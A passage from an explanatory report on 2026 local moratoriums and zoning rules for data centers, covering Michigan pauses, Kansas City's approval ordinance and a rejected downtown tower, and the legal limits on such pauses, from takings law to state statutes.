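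Opponents did win limits on noise and vibration, which residents had proposed by petition. The council adopted them unanimously on June 15, according to WKAR's *Mason City Council adopts citizen-initiated noise ordinance with plans to amend* (2026). Mayor Russell Whipple wanted a noise specialist to review the limits first. Adopting the measure kept it off the November ballot, and if voters had approved it, the council would have had to wait at least a year to change it.

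Opponents tried to put a recall of Whipple on the November ballot, but the county clerk rejected their petitions because the wording differed from the version election officials had approved. The opponents are now aiming for May 2027, according to WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor* (2026).

### From 19 pauses to more than 50

At least 19 Michigan communities had pauses in force at the end of January 2026, including 11 that had adopted them that month. WKAR's February 27 tracker lists 17 communities whose pauses began in January or earlier and were still active. The other two are Oneida Township, which the tracker omits, and Mason, which it lists separately because Mason's pause had ended by then.

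The number of Michigan communities with moratoriums grew quickly in the spring, reaching about 50 by late May. The news outlet MLive calculated that the moratoriums covered more than 1,500 square miles, about the size of Rhode Island. That is less than 3 percent of Michigan's land.

Michigan Public counted at least 52 communities that had adopted pauses by the end of June, though some of the earlier pauses had already ended or were close to their deadlines. Lansing adopted a six-month pause in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, had voted against a pause in May (Michigan Public, 2026). Ypsilanti's water utility also approved a one-year ban on supplying water to data centers, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026).

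In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, from a University of Michigan survey in the spring, 39 percent of local governments reported having a moratorium and another 33 percent were considering one. Michigan has more than 1,700 local governments, so 39 percent of all of them would be several hundred, many more than the news counts. The question may have gone only to places where data centers were already an issue. But the news counts probably also miss some small townships, as WKAR's missed Oneida.

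Progress on permanent rules has been uneven. Oakland Charter Township adopted its ordinance in May, allowing data centers in one district with special approval. Lenox Township began with a four-month pause in February, but its planning commission did not recommend rules until July 27. Williamstown Township's planning commission voted 9-0 in August to postpone its draft so it could compare it with a model from the Michigan Townships Association. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises local governments on their pauses, told Michigan Public that even six months to a year might be a "pretty tight timeline" for this work.

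## Kansas City, Missouri, requires approval instead of a pause

Kansas City, Missouri, had already drafted rules for data centers, while most of the cities that paused them in January 2026 were just starting to write theirs. On January 15, the Kansas City council voted unanimously for Ordinance 251031, which ended the automatic approval of data centers but let developers keep applying.

### A data center as a kind of radio station

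Counts of Kansas City's data centers ranged from 30 to 36, and the city had no zoning rules written for them. It classed them as "communications service establishments," like radio and television studios. This let developers build them by right in nearly any part of the city, according to *Kansas City just changed its zoning* from KCUR, the local public radio station.

That category may have suited a room of telephone equipment, but it also covered hyperscale campuses. Meta's $1 billion complex in the Northland, the part of the city north of the Missouri River, began operating in August 2025. Councilmember Nathan Willett complained that a fast-food restaurant often got more community engagement than a $500 million data center.

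The city's comprehensive plan had recommended looking at "large format uses," buildings that use a lot of land and energy but employ few people, according to the City of Kansas City's *KC Development Code Refresh*. Warehouses and data centers were the main examples. A planner told a council committee in December 2025 that the zoning code had no such category, according to UMKC's *This Week at City Hall* (2025), a university blog. Willett already favored treating data centers as industrial in the summer of 2025, UMKC reported.

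Staff published a revised draft on September 5, 2025, and took it to the City Plan Commission on October 1. The council committee sent an amended version to the full council on January 13, according to tldrgov's *Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee* (2026), a summary of the meeting record.

For more than four months, developers could read the stricter rules and still apply under the old ones. A short moratorium in September would have prevented that. In the public comments on the draft, the City of Kansas City's *LFU Revised Code Amendment* (2025), at least one resident asked for a moratorium on new data centers and suggested that it last at least five years.

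### What the city allows, and where

The ordinance moved data centers from the code's commercial uses to its industrial ones. Those under 500,000 square feet belong to a new category called "Data Centers." Larger ones are "Large Format Uses," along with very large warehouses and factories. KCUR described the rules by district, presumably using "small" and "bigger" for the two categories:

| District | Under 500,000 square feet | 500,000 square feet or more |
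|---|---|---|
| Rural, residential, neighborhood and retail | Only with a rezoning or special use permit | Only with a rezoning or special use permit |
| Downtown | Special use permit | Not allowed |
| Heavy business and commercial | Allowed | Special use permit |
| Manufacturing | Allowed, with new standards | Allowed, with new standards |
| Master-planned development | Allowed, with new standards | Allowed, with new standards |

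A developer can therefore build without a special use permit in manufacturing and master-planned districts, and in heavy commercial districts if the data center is under 500,000 square feet. KCUR also wrote, more loosely, that the smaller category needs a special use permit, but its district-by-district account is probably more reliable.

Even projects that need no special use permit no longer get automatic approval. Development plans must go out for public feedback, and the council makes the final decision on most of them. The new standards include noise limits and a minimum distance between the data center and the property line.

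The size threshold is high, at more than six times the largest data center that Madison's proposed ordinance would allow anywhere. By the planner Nichols's ratios, a 500,000-square-foot building would hold about 42 to 100 MW of computing equipment, so a project near the top of the "smaller" category could use as much power as a hyperscale center. At the density of the Saline Township campus in Michigan, a building that size would draw more than 400 MW. The threshold suits the comprehensive plan's concern with land better than residents' concerns about electricity.

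The committee's amended version of the ordinance also requires applicants to show that they will have adequate electricity and water service. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, they would do this with "will-serve" letters, in which Kansas City Water and the electric company Evergy confirm that they can and intend to supply the project. Smart Cities Dive reported that only larger data centers need the letters, but according to the city, the requirement applies to all data centers. The requirement could stop a project that the utilities lack the capacity to supply. It would not limit how much electricity or water a project uses, or prevent the utilities from passing the cost of new equipment on to other customers.

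In buildings close to the street, a smaller data center may occupy no more than half of the ground floor. The aim, as in Madison's draft, is to keep sidewalks busy. One existing data center downtown fills its building's whole ground floor, behind windows covered in purple film. It can presumably stay, because the zoning code protects a lawful use when the city starts requiring a special use permit for it, as long as the use continues (the City of Kansas City's *Introductory Provisions*).

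### The moratorium the council did pass

At the same meeting, the council adopted a five-year moratorium on detention facilities that the city does not own or operate. It covers pending and new applications and lasts until January 15, 2031. News reports had named Kansas City as a possible site for a detention facility holding up to 10,000 people. Mayor Quinton Lucas said residents wanted the city to focus on economic development and housing, according to the City of Kansas City's *Kansas City Passes Moratorium on Non-Municipal Detention Facilities* (2026).

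The council was willing to use a moratorium, and it adopted this one the day the mayor introduced it. The council members KCUR quoted on data centers did not explain why they chose not to pause those too. Willett said the ordinance would "better guide the process" and give residents more input if developers proposed more data centers. Councilmember Eric Bunch called the ordinance one step and wanted to know more about the environmental effects.

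Kansas City probably chose to require approval rather than pause development because it had a finished ordinance it could adopt that afternoon, while Madison and Roswell needed time to write their rules. The mayor's emphasis on economic development may also have counted against a pause, since data centers were among the largest investments on offer.

City Manager Mario Vasquez told the council that Kansas City seemed to be "at the cutting edge of regulation" and that many other city managers had asked for copies of the ordinance. San Antonio and Minneapolis later chose case-by-case approval as well.

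### Too strict for an architect, too weak for residents

Justin Murray, an architect, submitted one of the few public objections to regulating data centers more strictly. He argued that the rules would not reduce demand for data centers and might send developers elsewhere, depriving the city of construction jobs and tax revenue. He also called the ordinance "poorly defined" and doubted that it would reduce energy or water use much.

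Murray's firm, Bell/Knott & Associates, specializes in data centers and has built at least three in the Kansas City area, so it stood to lose work. But he had a point about energy and water, because a data center that obtained its utility letters could use as much of either as the utilities agreed to supply.

Most of the more than 100 residents who submitted testimony online asked for stricter regulation. Brooke Bowlin of KC Data Center Watchdog, a group that wants to end data center development in the area, called the ordinance "just the first step." Katie Currid, another organizer, wanted to know how much the city was giving developers in incentives and whether the developers' new substations and water facilities were raising her bills.

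It is too early to tell whether the rules have driven much investment away. They did not deter the developer of a downtown tower, who filed plans five months later.

### A 384-foot tower in Quality Hill

Revitalization Unlimited, a private equity fund in Miami, wanted to build a 20-story data center at 10th and Central streets in Quality Hill, a downtown neighborhood. The tower would have replaced the Western Newspaper Union building, which dates from the early twentieth century and is on the National Register of Historic Places. *Developer Wants to Build 20-Story Data Center Tower* (Crow, 2026) reports that the plans called for a 140,880-square-foot building with a 4,140-square-foot coffee shop.

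The tower would have generated its own electricity with natural gas fuel cells, independent of Evergy, with diesel generators for backup. KCUR's *Kansas City could get a 20-story data center* (2026) reported that the tower's architect compared its yearly water use to 70 percent of a golf course's, which the station estimated at nearly 140 million gallons. That seems very high for a building with closed-loop cooling, and the estimate depends on how much water a typical golf course uses.

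Steve Austin, the fund's chief executive, thought the project could bring the city $20 million to $25 million a year in taxes. He also said, "We have no idea if this project's even financeable."

#### How the January rules applied

At 140,880 square feet, the tower was in the smaller category, which the city allows downtown with a special use permit. The developer could not have applied to build a project in the larger category there. The tower had to meet the noise and distance standards, and if it stood close to the street, the data center could take up no more than half of the ground floor.

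The coffee shop looks like a response to that last rule. The tower's floors would have averaged about 7,000 square feet, so if the ground floor was average, the shop would have filled more than half of it. The rule would have put a business at street level, but the 19 floors above would still have had very few people in them.

Utility capacity was a weaker test. The architect said Kansas City's water utility would serve the building, and the gas company Spire confirmed it would support the project. A letter from the electric utility, Evergy, would have meant little because the tower would not have relied on the grid. In July, New Orleans's planning staff proposed prohibiting on-site generation except for backup, which would have ruled out this design.

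The most important change gave the city the power to reject a data center. Under the old code, the developer could probably have treated the data center as a communications service and built it without a vote on whether it belonged downtown.

#### Fifty-five speakers and no letters of support

More than 80 residents came to a public meeting on July 20, and most opposed the tower. Some worried that its cooling equipment would make a hot part of the city hotter. Bunch and Councilmember Crispin Rea, who represent the district, came out against the project later that month, partly because it would replace a historic building, according to *Council Dudes Fight Proposed Downtown Kansas City Data Center* (2026), a post on the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City.

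The City Plan Commission voted 6-0 against the tower on August 5, after nearly two hours of testimony from 55 people. It had received 475 letters opposing the project and none supporting it, according to KCUR's *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*. Chris Miller, a partner in the fund, said many of the objections were "not founded in fact" and asked for time to commission an independent study, but the commissioners decided they had enough information to vote.

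Commissioner Matt Hasek said the tower was "not a productive use of downtown space" and that the old building had almost twice the productive capacity. The commissioners were mainly concerned about the location and the small benefit to the city. They could reject a project on those grounds even if it met every noise and distance standard.

Nichols dislikes this uncertainty in case-by-case permits. An independent study might have addressed some of the complaints about noise and pollution, but it could not have changed how few people a data center employs. The commission could reasonably decide the jobs question without waiting for a study.

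Before the hearing, Mayor Lucas said he was "always interested in welcoming new businesses to town," according to Flatland's *Nick's Picks*. Afterward he supported the commission's decision and said the council was very unlikely to reverse it.

The proposal went to the council anyway. On November 10, Rea said he would vote against it that week and would support preserving the building and providing affordable housing, according to *Council Dudes Restate Opposition Against Downtown KC Data Center* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). *Kansas City denies downtown data center* (Keegan, 2026) reported on November 12 that the council had unanimously rejected the tower.

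The new process gave residents a say they would not have had a year earlier, but this project was easy to refuse. It had no financing, would have demolished a historic building and had almost no public support. A hyperscale campus in a manufacturing district would be harder to refuse, because the code allows data centers there and the city could expect more tax revenue.

#### A promise not to demolish the building

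The developer's intentions were also unclear. On December 31, 2025, a company affiliated with the fund recorded a preservation easement, a legal restriction meant to protect the building permanently. The Kansas City Defender, a local news outlet, pointed out that the easement contradicted the demolition plans the developer filed in June. Ethan Starr, who directs the nonprofit Historic Kansas City, raised the same problem at the August hearing.

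Some residents suspected that the plan for a 20-story tower was a way to win tax breaks, according to a KCUR article by Flores (2026). An owner who gives up the right to redevelop a historic building can sometimes claim a federal tax deduction based on the value lost, and the plan might help the owner argue that this value was high.

That is only a suspicion, but Austin did say the choice between preserving the building and building the tower depended on whether the fund could claim the deductions. If the easement is as permanent as the Defender describes, the tower might have been impossible even with the council's approval.

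### Port KC's incentives

The January ordinance did not change how developers get tax breaks. The Port Authority of Kansas City, or Port KC, handles many of these tax breaks. It is an economic development agency that can grant large incentives without public approval. In August 2025, Port KC announced a $100 billion campus of six hyperscale data centers in the Northland. Its chief executive, Jon Stephens, said the project would create high-value jobs and improve infrastructure.

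KCUR reported that Port KC had given data centers more than $100 billion in tax breaks. That figure is probably the campus's announced value, since a tax break as large as the whole investment would be extraordinary. The true amount is unclear, which supports Currid's complaint that residents cannot easily find out what the public is giving up.

Willett wanted the city to scrutinize the agency more closely, and KC Data Center Watchdog wanted new restrictions on it. On January 15 Mayor Lucas proposed an oversight board to coordinate the policies of the city's economic development bodies. The council sent the proposal to a committee, according to tldrgov's *Council* (2026). It is unclear whether the board would have any power over Port KC's incentives for data centers.

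### A study after the rules, and a stalled task force

Council members Ryana Parks-Shaw and Melissa Patterson Hazley introduced Resolution 260075 at the January 15 meeting. It required the city manager to study how data centers affect the environment, water and electricity rates, and the local economy, and to review the city's incentive policies. The council referred it to a committee that day and later passed it.

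Kansas City adopted its rules first and ordered the broader study afterward, while Madison's planners did their research during the pause. This gave Kansas City some protection right away, but developers could keep applying during the study, and any resulting stricter limits might come too late to apply to their projects. It is unclear whether the city manager has reported back.

In July, Willett proposed Ordinance 260638, which would have created a 13-member Data Center Transparency Task Force that dissolved after two years. The task force was to recommend ways to protect utility customers, set guidelines for community benefits and make the approval process more open, according to UMKC (2026).

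The campaigners who had asked for more transparency opposed the task force. They objected that the mayor would appoint its members and that requiring expertise in fields like energy development could favor the industry. They also thought the council would use the task force as an excuse to delay real protections, according to Tony's Kansas City's *Activists Oppose Task Force & Demand Kansas City Data Center Ban* (2026). Their worry about delay was reasonable, because the proposed task force would last two years and came without a moratorium. Dane County, Wisconsin, also has an advisory committee, but the county has paused hyperscale projects in the areas it zones.

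The ordinance came off a committee's agenda in August and went to legal review. *Kansas City Data Center Task Force Delay* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) reported that Sunrise Movement KC, a climate group that had fought the ordinance, said it was unlikely to return and called for a complete ban on data centers. The campaigners stopped the task force but have not won a ban, and the city lost a forum that could have examined Port KC's incentives in public.

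### Jackson County's pause nears its end

Kansas City had not passed a moratorium, but Jackson County, which includes its downtown, did. On June 22, 2026, the county legislature approved a 180-day pause on processing land use applications for data centers and battery storage, according to *Jackson County Legislature approves 180-day moratorium* (Kaut, 2026). Legislators had first considered 120 days but wanted more time to study the long-term effects, according to *Jackson County Moratorium Against Data Centers Moves Forward* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026).

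Manny Abarca, who chairs the legislature, said the county was "pressing pause—not stopping progress." He cited a town hall in Independence, a city east of Kansas City, where residents had asked for a say before officials made such large decisions. The county planned to write permanent rules and require more public notice, according to *Amid Outrage* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026).

The county's pause probably has little effect within Kansas City, which has its own zoning code and decides on its own applications. It also does not apply to the Northland, where Google, Meta and Port KC have concentrated their hyperscale projects, because that part of the city is in Clay and Platte counties. The county's rules mainly affect land outside the cities, where a developer might otherwise look for a site.

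*Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that county legislators held a public forum on permanent rules at the start of October. If the 180 days began with the vote, the pause will end around December 19 unless the legislature extends it.

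## Why missing zoning rules can justify a pause, and where that power ends

Most of the governments that paused data centers in January 2026 relied on some version of this legal argument:

1. A local government may regulate land use to protect public health, safety and welfare.
2. Its zoning code has no rules written for data centers.
3. It could not undo the projects it approved before it had rules.
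4. It may therefore stop approvals for a short time while it writes them.

A draft ordinance from Savannah, Georgia, makes the argument in more than 20 introductory clauses. It would impose a 155-day pause on data centers of 10 MW or more and on converting large warehouses into data centers of any size. The draft cites Georgia court decisions for much of its reasoning, presumably because the city expected a developer to sue.

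### Whether the government has the power

Local governments generally have only the powers their state gives them, so even a reasonable pause can be invalid. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause on May 12, 2026, and the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on land rights and approvals for a 1,235 MW data center. It asked for $100 million and argued that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally lack zoning authority, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

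The commissioners repealed the pause on June 4, about three weeks after adopting it. They wanted to protect taxpayers from possible damages, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). They adopted a development checklist instead, and the company dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. No court ruled on whether the county had the authority to impose the pause.

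Cities usually have zoning power, but it does not cover everything that worries their residents. To avoid a conflict with the Georgia Public Service Commission, Savannah's drafters wrote that their pause would not regulate the electricity supply.

### Whether the code already forbids data centers

A zoning code that does not mention data centers may already prohibit them, as staff in New Orleans and officials in Griffin, Georgia, concluded. Either city could have stopped a developer by refusing to change its code.

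A pause can still be useful in such a place. A developer can challenge a staff interpretation more easily than a written rule. The code may also be unlawful if it leaves no place for a legitimate business, as Griffin's officials seem to have feared. During a short pause, the city can at least answer a challenge by saying that it is writing rules to fix the problem.

Madison had a better reason to act than New Orleans, because landowners in Madison could already seek approval under the city's old telecommunications category. But if the city removed that option, a developer there could also point to a clearer loss.

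### What a city could not undo later

*Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter from the Wisconsin law firm Boardman Clark, warns municipalities that an existing data center could keep operating even if they later banned data centers. If a council approves a campus in the wrong place, it may remain there for decades.

Some other mistakes are easier to correct after a data center is built. The City of Madison regulates noise, lighting, stormwater and sewer discharge through separate local codes, and a city can generally tighten rules like these for existing buildings too. The argument for a pause is therefore strongest when officials are worried about the size and location of data centers.

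Some state laws also require officials to show that the danger is urgent. In Imperial County, California, supervisors reversed their approval of a data center of nearly 1 million square feet and adopted a 45-day freeze, which they later extended. The developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, sued in June, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*. The company argues that an emergency freeze requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that community opposition is not enough. WilmerHale reported that at a July 28 hearing, the court pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified the freeze.

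Madison and Northville might have struggled to meet that standard, because neither had a data center application. Their states do not appear to require an emergency for an ordinary zoning pause.

### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the owner severely enough. Landowners have argued that a moratorium takes their property for as long as it lasts.

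The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from new development was clouding Lake Tahoe, so a regional agency stopped almost all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a plan. The first moratorium lasted two years and the next eight months. Owners who had bought lots to build houses sued for compensation.

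The landowners wanted a rule that the government must automatically pay whenever it deprives an owner of all economic use of land, however briefly. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, in which a state law had made two residential lots worthless. The Supreme Court held there that a regulation eliminating all of a property's value is automatically a taking.

The justices rejected the owners' argument 6 to 3. The majority reasoned that a court must consider the whole property, including the years after a moratorium ends, when the land regains its value. Justice John Paul Stevens also worried that if governments had to pay for every delay, they might rush their plans or give up moratoriums, and landowners would hurry to build before new rules arrived.

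Courts instead weigh the circumstances of each case, using factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City*, a 1978 decision:

- how much the regulation reduced the property's value
- how far it interfered with reasonable expectations on which the owner had based an investment
- the character of the government's action, including whether it singled out a few owners to bear a public burden

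Stevens wrote that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism" but declined to set a limit, because the trial court had found 32 months reasonable for the Tahoe plan. The trial court had also found no taking under the *Penn Central* factors, since buyers around the lake typically waited 25 years to build and the owners had offered no specific evidence of harm.

Data center pauses are much narrower than the Tahoe moratorium, which stopped owners from building anything. A landowner in Madison can still build offices or a warehouse. The automatic rule in *Lucas* does not apply even to a 95 percent loss of value. RCM Hill had contracts to buy its Texas land for roughly $100,000 an acre, presumably far more than it was worth as farmland, but losing that premium would not have made the land worthless.

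A developer who had already spent heavily would have a stronger argument that the pause interfered with its investment expectations. A vacation lot is also more likely to regain its value after a pause than a data center, whose tenant may go elsewhere during a year's delay. Still, most developers probably have a better chance under state law than under the Constitution.

In his dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist said the Tahoe ban had really lasted almost six years, because a court order had continued to block construction. He thought the distinction between temporary and permanent bans was weak, since the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. The majority did not decide whether a series of renewed moratoriums, which the owners called "rolling moratoria," could be a taking. That question matters more to DeKalb County, Georgia, which has extended its pause repeatedly,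 than to a city with a single 12-month pause.

### Wisconsin's two kinds of moratorium

Wisconsin has a statute on development moratoriums, section 66.1002, but Madison probably did not rely on it. After a state appeals court upheld a town's moratorium under more general language, the Wisconsin Realtors Association persuaded lawmakers to pass the statute, according to the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020).

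To impose a moratorium under Wisconsin's statute, a municipality needs a written report from an engineer, or from either an engineer or a public health professional if the threat is to health or safety. It must also hold a public hearing with 30 days' notice. The moratorium can last up to 12 months, and the municipality can extend it once by up to six. The statute covers only requests for rezoning and divisions of land.

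Madison withholds zoning certificates, which are not on that list, and the tracker *Wisconsin Moratoria* records that the pause created a new section of the city's zoning code. The council most likely used its general zoning power. A draft ordinance in the Village of Ashwaubenon's *Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium* explicitly relies on that power, stating that the village's 12-month pause is not a "development moratorium" under section 66.1002. The City of Sheboygan's *Temporary Data Center Development Moratorium* also cites the zoning law.

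This approach avoids the engineer's report and the fixed time limit. A developer could object that lawmakers set those conditions to restrain local governments, which should not escape them by renaming a pause. A city could answer that lawmakers chose which applications to cover and left out zoning permits. Boardman Clark treats both kinds of moratorium as available to municipalities.

If Madison extends its pause past January 2027, it would be prudent to add no more than six months, to keep the total within the statute's 18-month limit even if the statute does not apply. Wisconsin law lets municipalities without zoning freeze changes in land use for longer, up to two years, while they write a code. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) concluded that *Tahoe-Sierra* had effectively upheld a similar two-year provision.

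Wisconsin cities disagree about whether they can use a moratorium to wait for the state to write rules. Madison believes it cannot, while Sheboygan's ordinance lists "anticipated changes to state law" among its reasons. Madison's position is safer because a council controls its own drafting schedule but not the legislature's.

Boardman Clark also advises that Wisconsin municipalities can currently use zoning to ban data centers outright. If that is correct, Madison could lawfully adopt its proposed ban on data centers larger than 75,000 square feet.

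### Roswell's earlier moratorium, on billboards

An earlier case involving Roswell, Georgia, helped settle the state's law on moratoriums. In November 1999 a trial court struck down the city's sign rules, and the council stopped accepting applications for large billboards until January 1. Outdoor Systems filed four applications during the freeze and sued when the city did not approve them. The trial court ruled for the company because the city had not met the notice requirements of Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law.

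In *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that ruling. The majority held that the notice and hearing requirements apply only to a "final legislative action," and that a one-month pause was an intermediate step. Residents and businesses had been able to comment on the proposed sign rules at a December hearing. The majority also stressed that the pause was brief, covered only large signs and responded to a court order.

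Justice Benham agreed with the result but accused the majority of inventing an exemption. Benham thought the pause was not zoning because it treated every district alike. Justice Carley dissented, arguing that the pause was final for anyone who had a right to apply under the existing rules.

Roswell's data center pause initially ran 90 days, three times as long, and no court had struck down the city's code. That emergency term is still fairly easy to defend under the majority's reasoning. The extensions are harder to defend as a brief intermediate step, especially if the pause lasted until September. A city can reduce the legal risk by giving notice and holding a hearing before it adopts or extends a pause. Savannah's draft follows the hearing requirements and allows one extension of up to 60 days, for a maximum of 215 days.

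*Zoning Cases*, a review of Georgia precedents, describes a county whose zoning ordinance was invalid because officials had skipped required procedural steps. The state Supreme Court ruled that this left no legal restrictions on the land, and that the county had to approve the owner's proposed use.

### New Orleans has written permission

New Orleans' charter expressly authorizes temporary prohibitions, so the city does not have to infer that power from a general zoning law. The City of New Orleans' *Temporary Prohibitions* quotes Section 3-126 of the charter, which allows them for a limited time if residents' health, safety or welfare requires it. Interim zoning districts are one form they can take under the city's zoning ordinance.

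A developer would therefore have trouble arguing that New Orleans cannot pause a land use. The developer could still argue that this pause was unnecessary, or that it lacked full legal force until the council adopted an ordinance months after its January motion.

### Michigan restricts bans

Michigan's exclusionary zoning law, section 125.3207 of its compiled laws, makes a hidden ban much riskier there than in Wisconsin. Michigan Public explains that a local government cannot completely prohibit a land use if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for the use. The Saline Township lawsuit ended in a settlement, so it did not establish what counts as a need for data centers. A developer might cite companies' willingness to spend billions on data centers as evidence of need, while a township might answer that existing centers already serve its residents.

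A pause on all data centers excludes them completely while it lasts. Townships can defend it as a temporary step toward rules that will allow data centers somewhere. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan communities, said case law showed that pauses of six months to a year were generally defensible. Courts consider whether the length is reasonable for the work of researching and drafting the rules.

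Whether a council acts by resolution or by ordinance can also matter. The City of Saline adopted its pause by resolution, which a council can usually pass more quickly than an ordinance. One objection is that a zoning ordinance is a local law, so a council should need another ordinance to suspend it. A city could reply that a pause only delays applications and leaves the zoning text unchanged. Georgia's justices split over a similar question in the billboard case.

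Marengo Township, near Albion, avoided most of the problem by passing its moratorium as an ordinance. However, its *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lets the board extend the one-year pause by resolution. A landowner who would suffer "immediate and irreparable harm" from an extension can ask for a waiver at a public hearing. The waiver lets the township exempt one owner without ending the whole pause, but it does not settle whether a resolution is enough to extend the pause.

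### An application before, during and after a pause

Vested rights, a developer's protection against later rules, often depend on the date of an application. In Wisconsin, the requirements in force when a developer submits a zoning application continue to apply unless both sides agree otherwise, according to an annotation published by the Wisconsin Legislature. Suppose a company wants to build a 60,000-square-foot data center in Madison, where the pause took effect on January 24, 2026, and expires a year later:

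| When the company applies | Rules that apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2026 | The old code | The city must process the application despite the pause |
| June 2026 | The old code plus the moratorium | The city cannot issue a zoning certificate |
| February 2027, with new rules in force | The new rules | The project must meet the size, location and noise requirements |
| February 2027, if the pause has lapsed without new rules | The old code | The company can claim the old rules even if the council adopts new ones in March |

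The moratorium would not apply to the January applicant, who would have filed after the council's vote but before the pause took effect. The June applicant could not claim a right to build under the old code alone, because the moratorium was already part of the city's rules when that applicant filed.

It is debatable which application gives a developer vested rights. Boardman Clark writes that it is typically the one for a building permit, but in Madison the company would need a zoning certificate before the city could issue that permit. A careful developer would apply for both as early as possible.

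Other places treat pending applications less generously. Savannah's draft would suspend them until the pause ended but preserve their filing dates, which would keep applicants' places in line and perhaps their claim to the earlier rules.

### Developers who had already applied

When Chatham County, North Carolina, paused data centers for 12 months, ECO TIP West had already spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW project, according to the company's complaint. The company also says a county zoning permit had confirmed that the use was "permitted by right." The land was zoned for heavy industry, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). If those facts are right, the county will have difficulty arguing that it had not yet decided whether a data center belonged there.

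The company also claims that the county violated the state's law on moratoriums, according to *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium* (Dixon, 2026). North Carolina regulates how local governments adopt moratoriums. Charlotte, for example, planned a public hearing with two weeks' notice because its proposed 150-day pause was longer than 60 days (City of Charlotte, 2026).

In Gibraltar, Michigan, the developer Raeden applied in February 2026 to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel mill site, and the city adopted a pause on March 9. Raeden and the landowner sued in federal court. They argue that existing zoning allowed the project and that the "timing, text, and surrounding circumstances" show the city adopted the pause to defeat their application (Oladimeji, 2026, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*). Raeden told WXYZ that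 it wanted the city to review the application, but under the existing code. The city declined to comment on the litigation.

Another developer, K-Nova II, sued directly in the Supreme Court of Ohio. It asked the court to order the village of Commercial Point to process and vote on the company's site plan despite an 18-month moratorium, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*.

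Most of the governments that acted in January are less exposed to this kind of claim. Northville, Saline, Roswell and Madison had no applications on file, so no developer there could easily argue that a rule change had blocked its project. Waiting for an application would have given their councils a more concrete reason to act, but it would also have strengthened any lawsuit the applicant brought.

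### When a pause becomes a ban

A government that justifies a pause as time to write rules loses that justification if it finishes the rules or stops working on them. In the billboard case, the Supreme Court of Georgia contrasted Roswell's one-month pause with a Minneapolis "hold order" on a building permit, which a Minnesota court had declared void after nine years. The Georgia court did not say how long a pause could last.

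Marietta, Georgia, may have trouble using missing rules to justify its pause, because its council had rules ready in November 2026 but extended the moratorium through 2027, for a total of about a year and a half. City officials could say that residents' objections showed the rules needed more work, but they would then need to do that work. If disliking its choices were enough to justify an extension, a council could keep extending a pause forever.

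Harvey County, Kansas, approved an initial pause of almost three years, longer than the two Tahoe moratoriums combined. The comparison is not exact, since the Tahoe agency stopped nearly all construction on the affected land. But that agency had to write a regional plan for a lake shared by two states, and a county would have to explain why data center rules need as much time.

Evidence of progress on new rules would help a city defend its pause in court. Madison can point to its research, public meetings and finished draft. In New Orleans, a developer could quote council members who predicted in January that the ban would become permanent. The city could respond by citing its planners' July proposal to allow small and medium data centers.

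Governments that ban data centers permanently cannot defend the bans as temporary. Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers and denied Hexa Builders' application to build one of 1 million square feet. The company sued for $300 million on June 5, alleging violations of equal protection and free speech, and the case has moved to federal court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). A second New Jersey township faced a similar suit within a month (McKillop, 2026, *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*). These cases may help define how far local governments can go in excluding data centers, but they will not directly settle how long a pause can last.

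### State laws that could override a pause

No state appears to have passed a law in 2026 specifically to cancel local data center pauses, so developers have had to rely on older limits on local power, such as Texas counties' lack of zoning power or Michigan's restriction on exclusionary zoning.

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, instead limited what local governments could approve by ordering a one-year stop to discretionary state environmental permits for data centers expected to draw more than 50 MW. A town that welcomes such a project still can't get it built if it needs one of those permits. The Georgia bill would have gone further by barring cities and counties from issuing their own permits for data centers.

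## Energy, water and noise, and how much of them a city can control

A moratorium gives a city time to write rules, but those rules can cover only what the city has power over. Of the concerns officials cited most in January, cities have direct control over noise, some control over water, and very little over electricity or its price. Yet a large data center differs from the other buildings a zoning code regulates mostly in its electricity use.

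### What 100 megawatts means

A data center with a capacity of 100 MW does not draw all of it all the time. If it averages 80 percent, it uses this much electricity in a year:

100 MW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours ≈ 700,000 MWh

An average American home uses about 10.5 MWh a year, so the 100 MW data center uses as much electricity as roughly 67,000 homes. The Congressional Research Service estimates 80,000, presumably because it assumes the data center runs at full power around the clock.

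Outsiders can rarely check the 80 percent figure. According to a University of Florida article, data centers usually run at or near capacity. But *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cites industry reports of much lower use. At 50 percent, the same building would use as much electricity as about 42,000 homes.

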